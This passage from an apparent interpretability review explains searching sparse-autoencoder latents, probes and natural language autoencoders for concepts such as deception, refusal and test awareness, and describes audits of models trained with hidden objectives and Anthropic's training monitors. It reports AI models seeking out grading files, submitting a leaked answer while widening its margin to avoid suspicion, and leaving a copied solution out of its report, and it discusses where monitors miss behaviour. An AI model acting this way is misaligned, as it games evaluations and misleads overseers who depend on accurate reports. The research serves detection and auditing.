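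### Training text, layers and scattered concepts

Many SAEs are trained on web text, which contains few chat transcripts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, tests how much this matters for refusal. It compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small Qwen chat model, one on web text and the other on real conversations with chatbots. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The report then tries to rebuild the model's refusal direction (the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions) from a few latents of each SAE.

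A single latent from the chat SAE rebuilt the direction better than 32 from the web SAE. The chat SAE's top latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while the web SAE's top latents concerned things like the ends of assistant messages and line breaks in chemistry texts. The training text mattered more than the model, since an SAE trained on chats with the *base* model's activations rebuilt the direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only one SAE of each kind, on one small model.

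A dictionary trained without chat data can still be useful, since Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent in one. But ordinary text contains many villains and few assistants declining requests.

A search can also miss a concept because of the choice of layer. A dictionary for the middle layer has no latent for something the model computes only in later layers. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that models spread many concepts over several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer captures only part of each. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all of Claude's features, even in the one layer they studied.

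A behaviour can also be spread over several directions within a layer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including requests for hate speech, vague questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, were unanswerable or treated it as a person. The researchers found a core of latents shared between kinds of refusal, and others specific to particular kinds. A search that used only dangerous requests would probably find the core but miss many of the specific latents. Lying may be just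 as varied, since bluffing in a game has little in common with hiding a mistake.

Other concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as temperature, age and colour along curves rather than single directions. SAEs tend to cover such a curve with many overlapping latents, each active on part of it, so the concept is rarely visible in any one latent. If a model represents its confidence in a claim this way, a researcher looking for "the uncertainty latent" would find only latents that each cover part of the range.

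### Latents that the search passes over

The dictionary may cover a concept in a form that is hard to find. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Splitting lowers the scores that contrasts rely on. Suppose a latent is active on 80% of lies and on no honest answers, which gives it an AUC of 0.90. If a larger dictionary divides the same lies equally among ten latents, each is active on 8% of them and has an AUC of only 0.54. None would stand out in a ranking, although together they carry the same information. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) detects splitting by training classifiers on the best latent, then the best two, and so on. A large improvement from adding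 a latent suggests that the concept has been split.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" activated instead, and its decoder direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

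The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model's activation on "short" is the sum of the two. Under L1 training, using both latents adds a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent that points along the sum can reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can switch off the "starts with S" latent on that word without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't eliminate it.

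In a safety search, a general latent for false statements could be inactive whenever the model falsely claims to have finished a task, because a narrower latent has absorbed that case. A researcher who found the general latent might stop there and miss the narrower one. It is better to collect the false statements on which the best latent is inactive and repeat the search on those alone.

A search can also miss latents because they are redundant, meaning they can stand in for one another. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that some refusal-related latents stay dormant until others are suppressed. Ranking latents by activation or attribution on ordinary prompts gives any dormant latent a score of zero.

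### Searching for something known to be there

The simplest check is a positive control, in which the researcher runs the same search for a concept that the model certainly represents. If the search misses that concept, its failure to find a deception latent is very weak evidence that none exists.

The control should be about as rare as the target and equally hard to recognise from words alone. The Golden Gate Bridge would be a poor control for deception because its name makes it easy to recognise. The refusal latents in the confabulation study are a better control, but still an easy one. They show that the dictionary contains some latents related to how the model answers, but refusals have typical phrases and made-up answers usually don't. A closer match for lying might be whether the model is answering from a supplied document or from memory, since the same sentence can come from either.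 A classifier trained on the raw activations can first confirm that the model represents this difference.

Several controls are much better than one, but even ten give only a rough estimate of recall. If a search finds six of ten controls, its recall for such concepts is probably between 26% and 88%. A search that finds all ten could still miss a quarter of such concepts. Controls also come from the researcher's own list of concepts, so they may all be easier to think of than the real target. Models with a deliberately planted objective offer a more realistic test of recall.

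A classifier trained on raw activations can also help explain why a search found nothing. If the classifier recognises the behaviour on well-matched new texts but no small group of latents does, the information is in the model, and the problem is in the dictionary or the search. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, no SAE latent performed as well as such classifiers.

### Searching a second dictionary

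A second dictionary may contain latents that the first one lacks, even if the two differ only in their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, which shared only 30% of their latents. In a smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in just one of nine dictionaries. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less.

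However, a second dictionary may still represent a concept even if it lacks the matching latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the others. The latents that almost never reappeared still occupied much the same region of activation space in each dictionary, which suggests that each training run divided the region differently. If a candidate has no counterpart in a second dictionary, it is therefore worth checking whether a few of that dictionary's latents can together reconstruct the candidate's direction.

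Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents mattered much less for predicting text and more often responded to fragments of words. This is only partly reassuring for a safety search, because the test measured average performance on ordinary text. A latent for a rare kind of lie would have almost no effect on that average, however important it was when the model lied.

Even the latents with the largest effects can be unstable between training runs. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating them harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Most of the top latents helped rebuild the dominant direction, which an SAE can do in many equally good ways. In the two Gemma 2 models, where that direction was less dominant, most of the top 50 did recur. Before treating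 a high-ranking latent as a discovery, a researcher should check how much its decoder direction overlaps with the dominant one.

A larger dictionary helps find rarer concepts. The two larger Claude dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no equivalent in the smallest. But a larger dictionary isn't an independent check, because Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. Public dictionaries may also be less independent than they look. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. A dictionary for another layer, or one trained on different text, is more likely to reveal something new.

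### Estimating the total from the overlap

If we search the same dictionary by two routes, the overlap between the results gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists count wild animals this way. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. The method's assumptions are doubtful for latents, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

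Suppose a label search finds 40 relevant latents, attribution finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. Attribution found 10 of the label search's 40, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the relevant latents, its 50 imply a total of 200:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 50}{10} = 200$$

The two routes found 80 different latents between them, so about 120 would remain undiscovered. A small change in the overlap would change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 400, and an overlap of 15 would give 133.

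The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a latent more likely to be on the other. But two routes usually favour the same easily found latents, such as those with obvious vocabulary, and this correlation makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the dictionary could hold another 300 latents that neither route can detect. The lists and the estimate of 200 would stay the same, but the true total would be 500.

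The estimate can also be too high. A label search favours latents that detect a concept and attribution favours those that affect the output, so the overlap may be small even if each method has found most of the latents it favours. False positives also inflate the total. If 20 of attribution's 50 latents were irrelevant, and none of those were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 120. The researcher should therefore test the candidates before counting them. Even then, the estimate covers only latents in that dictionary and leaves out concepts that have none.

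### Training a dictionary on a chosen domain

If the checks suggest that the dictionary is the problem, one remedy is to train another on text in which the target is common. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* recommends this when an existing SAE fails on a safety-relevant task. It need not take much data. An SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of user instructions, without any answers, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on web text. Safe-SAIL took the same approach. Another remedy is to keep the general dictionary and train a small second one on the errors it makes on text from the domain.

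A specialised dictionary does worse outside its domain. The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on chats but 74% on web text, where the web SAE reached 81%. The researcher also has to choose the domain before training starts, so their hypothesis shapes the dictionary as well as the search. Training on examples of deception may produce better deception latents, but it is unlikely to help with a problem that nobody thought to include.

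## Two searches from start to finish: a planted objective and a model in training

One way to test a search is to plant an objective in a model and see whether people or AI agents who don't know about it can find it. When a developer trains a commercial model, nobody knows what there is to find, so the search has to cover a great many transcripts and someone has to check the ones it flags. Anthropic has used SAEs in both kinds of search.

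### An objective planted in Claude

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a Claude model to seek high scores from the reward models that rate its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. This model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases ranged from a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes to a harmful aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

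An auditor can therefore find both the individual biases and their root cause, which is that the model has learned about these flaws in reward models and exploits them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model without knowing what had been planted in it, and three found the objective. This result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the documents about the fictional paper.

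They also summarise a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, who replaced the human teams with AI agents so they could repeat the audit with different tools. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. One explanation is that, without those documents, the concept was too rare to get a latent. Another is that the SAE was merely a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents.

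Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran the audit again with an SAE trained only on generic data. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original game. A run counted as a success only if the agent established that the model had learned that its behaviours were documented biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate with any combination of tools. It revealed latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

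Plain text search did much better. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often tried "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages of training did worse, because they expected to find the cause in that data and mostly searched there. The training data would therefore have been enough to solve this case if the auditor had access to it and searched the right part. But most real problems probably aren't named in a training document.

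### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single planted objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example chats and others on documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

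The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

The agent could use the SAE tool without naming a concept. The researchers ran each model on 50 generic questions and listed the 50 most active latents at every token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose latents had no common theme, since these were probably noise. Both steps could remove useful latents. In the Kobe Bryant example, a cutoff at 50 would have dropped the latents for the Lakers and California. And the language model would probably not treat a single revealing latent as a common theme if the other 49 were about grammar.

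These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

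The three best tools need no access to activations. In the first, the target continues raw text without a chat format, which can bring out information that it does not reveal when it answers as an assistant. The helper model matters a great deal, because the three techniques gave no improvement when the agent wrote the prompts itself.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the tools that use activations helped more on models trained on documents and given the weaker confession training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger confession training, they made the agent slightly worse.

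The one clear success was with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes. The model was also one of 12, out of 56, that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well the SAE tool would do on a new model.

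In another case, the agents failed even though they had a closely related latent to work with. The planted behaviour was to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The latent was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating itself. A person or a stronger agent might have done better with the same list of latents. The benchmark therefore measures how much a particular agent gains from a particular SAE tool, and the dictionary may contain more information than the agent used.

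The models may also have been easier to audit than a naturally misaligned one, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces that are easy to interpret. That makes the SAEs' poor results more worrying. On the other hand, the 50 generic questions would probably not activate latents for behaviours that appear only in special situations. A search that began with a suspicious transcript would not have this problem.

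### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic did start from transcripts when it monitored the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the April 2026 system card. Its SAE covered a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The procedure had seven steps:

1. The researchers listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being in an evaluation, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
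2. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs for these concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to identify matching latents.
3. They added latents that had stood out in transcripts from their other investigations.
4. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the maximum activation of the latents on each one.
5. They flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
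6. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a latent was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
7. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

Because the latents will respond to topics as well as behaviour, this design relies on Claude and the human readers to separate the two. If Claude puts a real case in the wrong cluster, the search could miss it.

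The researchers flagged one transcript because a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task was scored. It eventually found files with the grading criteria. In another episode, the model had to delete files as part of a change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this plan.

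The second case is more interesting because the model's solution was valid, and a check of the result alone would probably have passed it. Anthropic is concerned that rewarding this kind of episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. That concern depends on the latent's label being right. Nobody reports steering with the latent or ablating it in this episode, so it is unclear whether the latent affected what the model did.

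Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring had uncovered, but never used the latents' activations as a training signal. Training on the activations might have taught the model to misbehave without activating the latents.

The section on this monitoring gives no false-positive rate and no estimate of how many bad episodes it missed. The threshold alone is little help in estimating either. If the threshold applies to each latent separately, each latent flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, however well it detects bad episodes. With 50 unrelated latents, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one. If the latents were related, their flags would overlap, so fewer transcripts would be flagged overall.

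A percentile threshold can also be too strict. Suppose 5% of the calibration transcripts contain reward hacking, and one latent ranks all of these above the rest. A threshold at the 99th percentile would catch a fifth of them. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give a rough idea of what the system misses. If a random sample of 300 contained no misconduct, the rate among all unflagged transcripts would probably be below 1%.

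The researchers also used latents to follow single transcripts from early versions of the model. In one, the user had told the model not to read certain records because they contained the answer to its task. The model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the breadth was accidental. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked answer with an artificially wide margin of error while latents for avoiding suspicion were active.

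This timing helps distinguish the accident from the cover-up. But the model also wrote in its reasoning that its margin should not look implausibly narrow, so a monitor that read only the text could probably have caught the cover-up too.

### Descriptions instead of latents

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, so there is no dictionary to search. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers can't check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses the quality of the reconstruction as a substitute.

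If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ is the reconstructor and $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the explained variance to between 60% and 80%.

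The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language,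 and later found such examples.

The main weakness of NLAs is that they invent details. On a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims. These findings all concern claims that a grader can check against the text the model had read. A claim such as "the model suspects a trap" can't be checked that way, and the verbalizer is a capable language model that might infer more than the activation contains.

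In the audit of the reward-pleasing model, agents with an NLA found the root cause even without access to training data, which agents with the SAE had not been able to do. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions across the answer and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

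The comparison with SAEs has two complications. The verbalizer began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional paper even though the verbalizer's training data didn't mention it. An auditor of a real model would have the same advantage. The researchers also placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to examine could have missed the root cause.

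NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. With an SAE, only the encoder has to run on those activations, so it is far more practical for screening large numbers of transcripts.

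### Measures of test awareness that barely agree

Anthropic used an NLA verbalizer to look for unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview. It first removed simulated audit transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer to the activation just before each of the model's turns in the rest. It found some form of test awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of it.

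The researchers also built a probe by contrasting prompts that say the situation is a test with prompts that describe the same situation without saying so. They found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgements based on descriptions.

Either method could be wrong. The researchers had built the probe from explicit statements such as "this is a test" and applied it to transcripts without such statements, so it may have measured the wrong thing. Or the verbalizer may have made up some of the suspicions in its descriptions. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods clearly flagged. In one of these, a user of a fictional credit union's assistant gave subtle signs of suicidal thoughts. The model responded as if to a real person, while the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety test.

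Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLA measurements of test awareness more directly on Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description of any token indicated test awareness. More than 5% of transcripts met this condition in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Steering with a direction for test awareness moved the measurements up or down as expected, and making the prompts more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged.

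These experiments are better evidence that the descriptions track something real than the correlation in Mythos Preview is, but they don't show that the rates are accurate. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as test-aware through error alone. Two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Apparently a description, much like a latent, can reflect the topic of a conversation rather than the model's own situation.

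### SAE latents in later system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE latents among its tools for investigating behaviour, along with attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. In one investigation from that audit, latents helped to check an explanation from an NLA. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outweighed a latent for the tool's result.

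By June 2026 the monitoring had changed. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, the researchers trained probes for a list of concerns and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. Claude then clustered and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and an AI investigator examined the worrying ones, mainly with an NLA. This division of labour makes sense because probes, unlike NLAs, take little enough compute to run on every transcript. It also fits Peng and colleagues' argument that simpler methods often beat SAEs when the researcher can name the concept in advance.

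The probes' names did not always match what they found. A probe for boredom flagged a coding session in which the model copied from a reference solution in the project's history. The task did not forbid this, but the model presented the choice as ordinary engineering and left it out of its final report.

Measuring test awareness remained difficult. The researchers used probes, NLA descriptions, and the model's own answer when asked afterwards whether the conversation had been an evaluation. These measures were only weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may have several aspects, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed.

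The researchers couldn't use SAE latents to measure a related concept, the model's awareness that something will grade its work. NLA descriptions indicated that this awareness was common in some coding environments and that the model usually didn't mention it. The researchers suggest that the dictionaries may lack the relevant latents or that their way of interpreting latents may be inadequate, since grader awareness combines several simpler ideas. More targeted data for training the SAE or interpreting its latents might help.

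Within the environments where grader awareness was common, contrast-based probes scored higher on the transcripts that the NLA had marked as aware than on the others. Simple directions in the activations therefore carried at least some information about grader awareness, which suggests a problem with the dictionary or the search.

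## Where the researcher's expectations enter, and how to limit them

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE learns, but every search of its latents depends on their choices. Some of these choices are obvious, such as the query words, but later ones are easy to overlook, such as which labels look interesting and when to stop.

### What each choice takes for granted

| The researcher chooses | Assumption | A check that could expose a mistake |
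|---|---|---|
| Query words | The labelling model described the latent in similar words | Add synonyms and opposites, and search output-based labels |
| Pairs of prompts | The two sets differ only in the behaviour | Change the wording and format, and run a loosely matched contrast too |
| Two versions of a model | The latents that cause the behaviour became more or less active | Add a model trained on harmless data about the same subject |
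| Output and baseline token | The behaviour happens at that word | Repeat with several alternatives |
| Grader's rubric | The rubric covers every effect that matters | Read a random sample of the steered answers |
| Labels worth pursuing | A relevant latent has a relevant-sounding label | Steer with a random sample of the rejected latents |
| Dictionary | The concept was common enough in the training text to get a latent | Search for a control concept that is about as rare |
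| Stopping point | The first convincing latent is the right one | Count every attempt, and test the latent on new prompts |

Asking a broader question doesn't avoid the problem. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a language model judged every latent in a public Llama dictionary and labeled 11,470 of them safety-related. The researcher doesn't have to list topics, but the result depends on what the judge associates with safety. A judge would probably reject a latent for compliments, even if the model being studied uses compliments to change the subject. The list also depends on the dictionary. The researchers retrained theirs on equal parts safety text and general text. With one set of prompts, 11,776 of the new dictionary's safety latents had index numbers that weren't on the original list.

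Deciding when to stop searching can bias the result as much as any other choice. Suppose a researcher tries different prompts, layers and scores until a convincing deception latent appears, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing one by coincidence. The chance of at least one false find within 20 attempts is 64%. If the researcher reports only the last attempt, readers will think the risk was 5%.

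### How much the researcher names in advance

The searches in the earlier sections fall into three groups:

- The researcher names the concept. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for labels about deception, Weng and colleagues picked four safety topics, Ma and colleagues ranked latents for reasoning, and Anthropic monitored the training of Mythos Preview with latents for a list of concepts.
- The researcher names only the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues studied an untrue answer and found a latent for inner conflict, Wang and colleagues studied misalignment and found sarcasm, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared bad answers with good ones and found the "provocative" latent, and Hoffend compared concealment with confession and found praise.
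- The researcher names neither. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agents the latents that were active on 50 generic questions, and Cho and colleagues grouped answers by attribution without marking any of them as bad.

A search can move from one group to another. Vetter and colleagues named only the behaviour at first, but then shortened their list by reading labels and favouring topics from earlier studies, which amounts to choosing by concept. Researchers who name a concept can still be surprised by its effect. Anthropic, for example, did not expect steering towards positive emotions to make destructive actions more common.

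Few searches avoid specifying in advance what to look for. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) comes close, because its detectors learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, moving one detector to SAE latents raised its average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806. Someone still has to decide which texts are safe and work out what is wrong with the flagged ones.

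### Does selection cancel the benefit of unsupervised training?

Every ranking has a top latent, even if the dictionary contains nothing relevant. The researcher reads the labels near the top, then notices and reports the ones that fit the hypothesis. On this view, unsupervised training keeps the researcher's expectations out of the dictionary, but they enter when someone searches it.

A researcher who expects to find latents related to lying can easily find some if the standard for relevance is loose. Suppose 3% of all labels could have something to do with lying, if secrecy, guilt, flattery, persuasion and anxiety all count. A random list of 100 latents would then contain at least one such label about 95% of the time.

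The usual reply is that the dictionary existed before anyone asked the question. A researcher who builds a direction from examples gets only the difference between those examples, but one who searches a dictionary picks from directions that somebody else's training run produced, and may find one that nobody would have thought to name. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found a latent for sarcasm, although nothing in their procedure mentioned it.

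A surprising result can still be wrong. A latent drawn at random would usually be surprising too, and people are good at finding explanations afterwards. The case for the sarcasm latents is stronger because it rests on a steering test that could have failed. Steering with them made GPT-4o misaligned, while steering with random latents almost never had that effect in the open models that Vetter and colleagues tested.

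Even a dictionary built before the researcher chose a question may divide up the model's activity arbitrarily. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with parts held at or near random values did about as well as fully trained ones at detecting concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

Those dictionaries were less random than they sound. In the mildest version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, which is high when unrelated directions have a similarity close to zero. Trained dictionaries may therefore be less arbitrary than the comparison suggests. Even so, a latent with a good label and a measurable effect could belong to one of many equally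 good ways of dividing up the same activity.

Picking a latent because its label fits favours the researcher's hypothesis, but this bias seems much less of a concern for measured effects. If steering with that latent works much better than steering with random ones, the result doesn't depend on the label, although it still depends on the prompts and the grader.

### Asking Claude about itself

In a 2024 experiment, Templeton and colleagues chose a subject, Claude 3 Sonnet itself, without specifying a particular concept or bad behaviour to look for. They asked the model a set of innocuous questions about itself and looked for the latents that were most active across the whole set. They then removed latents that were also active on a similarly formatted question about the weather. The remaining latents concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and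 ghosts or spirits.

Most people could have predicted that the search would return robots and consciousness. It also returned two less obvious concepts that nobody had named beforehand, ghosts and entrapment. A researcher searching the labels would have had little reason to type either word.

The choice of control still shaped the list. Using a question about the weather as the control removes latents for the chat format and for questions in general, but not latents for the subject of minds. The ghost latent might be just as active when a user asks whether an octopus is conscious, and it would then be weak evidence about how Claude represents itself. Asking the same questions about a person, an animal and a fictional robot would help to show whether a latent is specific to Claude or responds to minds in general. It would also help if several people wrote down their predictions first, so that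 calling a latent "unexpected" doesn't depend only on the researchers' impression afterwards.

Templeton and colleagues concluded only that Claude's representation of its assistant character uses common ideas about AI and is strongly humanlike. They declined to infer that the model has malicious goals or is conscious or self-aware, and they said it was unclear how the model uses these latents.

There is better evidence about a latent for dialogue and assistants, which was active on a wide range of chat-format prompts. Setting it to minus two times its maximum activation made the model drop its assistant persona and answer more like a human. Without a similar test, the ghost latent could be a passing association with no effect on the answer.

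### What the dictionary adds to the same prompts

A researcher who has written contrasting prompts could skip the dictionary and build a probe, which is a direction in the raw activations that separates the two sets. The simplest probe is the average activation on the positives minus the average on the negatives. Each activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, so the probe is

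$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{-} = \sum_{i=1}^{F}\left(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\right)\mathbf{d}_i + \left(\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}^{+} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}^{-}\right)$$

The probe mixes every difference between the two sets, while choosing a latent keeps one term of the sum and drops the rest.

This should help most when examples are scarce. Suppose the behaviour contributes a component of length 1, and 24 irrelevant differences each contribute a perpendicular component of length 0.5. With a single pair of prompts, the probe has a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the behaviour's direction. If the irrelevant differences vary at random from pair to pair, averaging over 24 pairs raises the similarity to about 0.89, and the dictionary can improve the probe much less. The researcher also has to decide which term to keep, often by reading labels,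 so part of the dictionary's advantage comes from the researcher's expectations.

Templeton and colleagues made this comparison in seven cases where steering with a latent had worked and one or two positive and negative examples had been enough to find the latent. They built a steering vector from the same kind of examples. For gender bias and agreement, the vector worked about as well as the latent. In the other five cases, including secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code, only the latent steered the model usefully. In the case studies where they examined the texts that most activated a probe direction, they couldn't interpret any of the directions.

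The comparison favours the latents because it included only cases where the latent had already worked. A fairer version would start from a list of concepts and try both methods on each. The researchers also tuned the strengths by hand, and acknowledged that vectors built from more examples might work as well as latents or better.

Larger comparisons are less favourable to SAEs, though they concern detection rather than steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on Gemma 2 9B using 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or names of basketball players. The difficult conditions included as few as two training examples, one class making up only 5% of the data, or up to half of the labels being corrupted. On average, SAE probes gave no advantage in any of them. When data was plentiful, SAE probes performed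 best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to a set of five ordinary methods made the final results slightly worse. SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

The SAE probes in that study used the latents with the largest differences in activation, whether or not their labels were relevant. Discarding latents with irrelevant labels may help. On two of the tasks with altered test texts, Kantamneni and colleagues cut a probe from eight latents to the one whose label a language model judged most relevant, and the AUC rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on the other.

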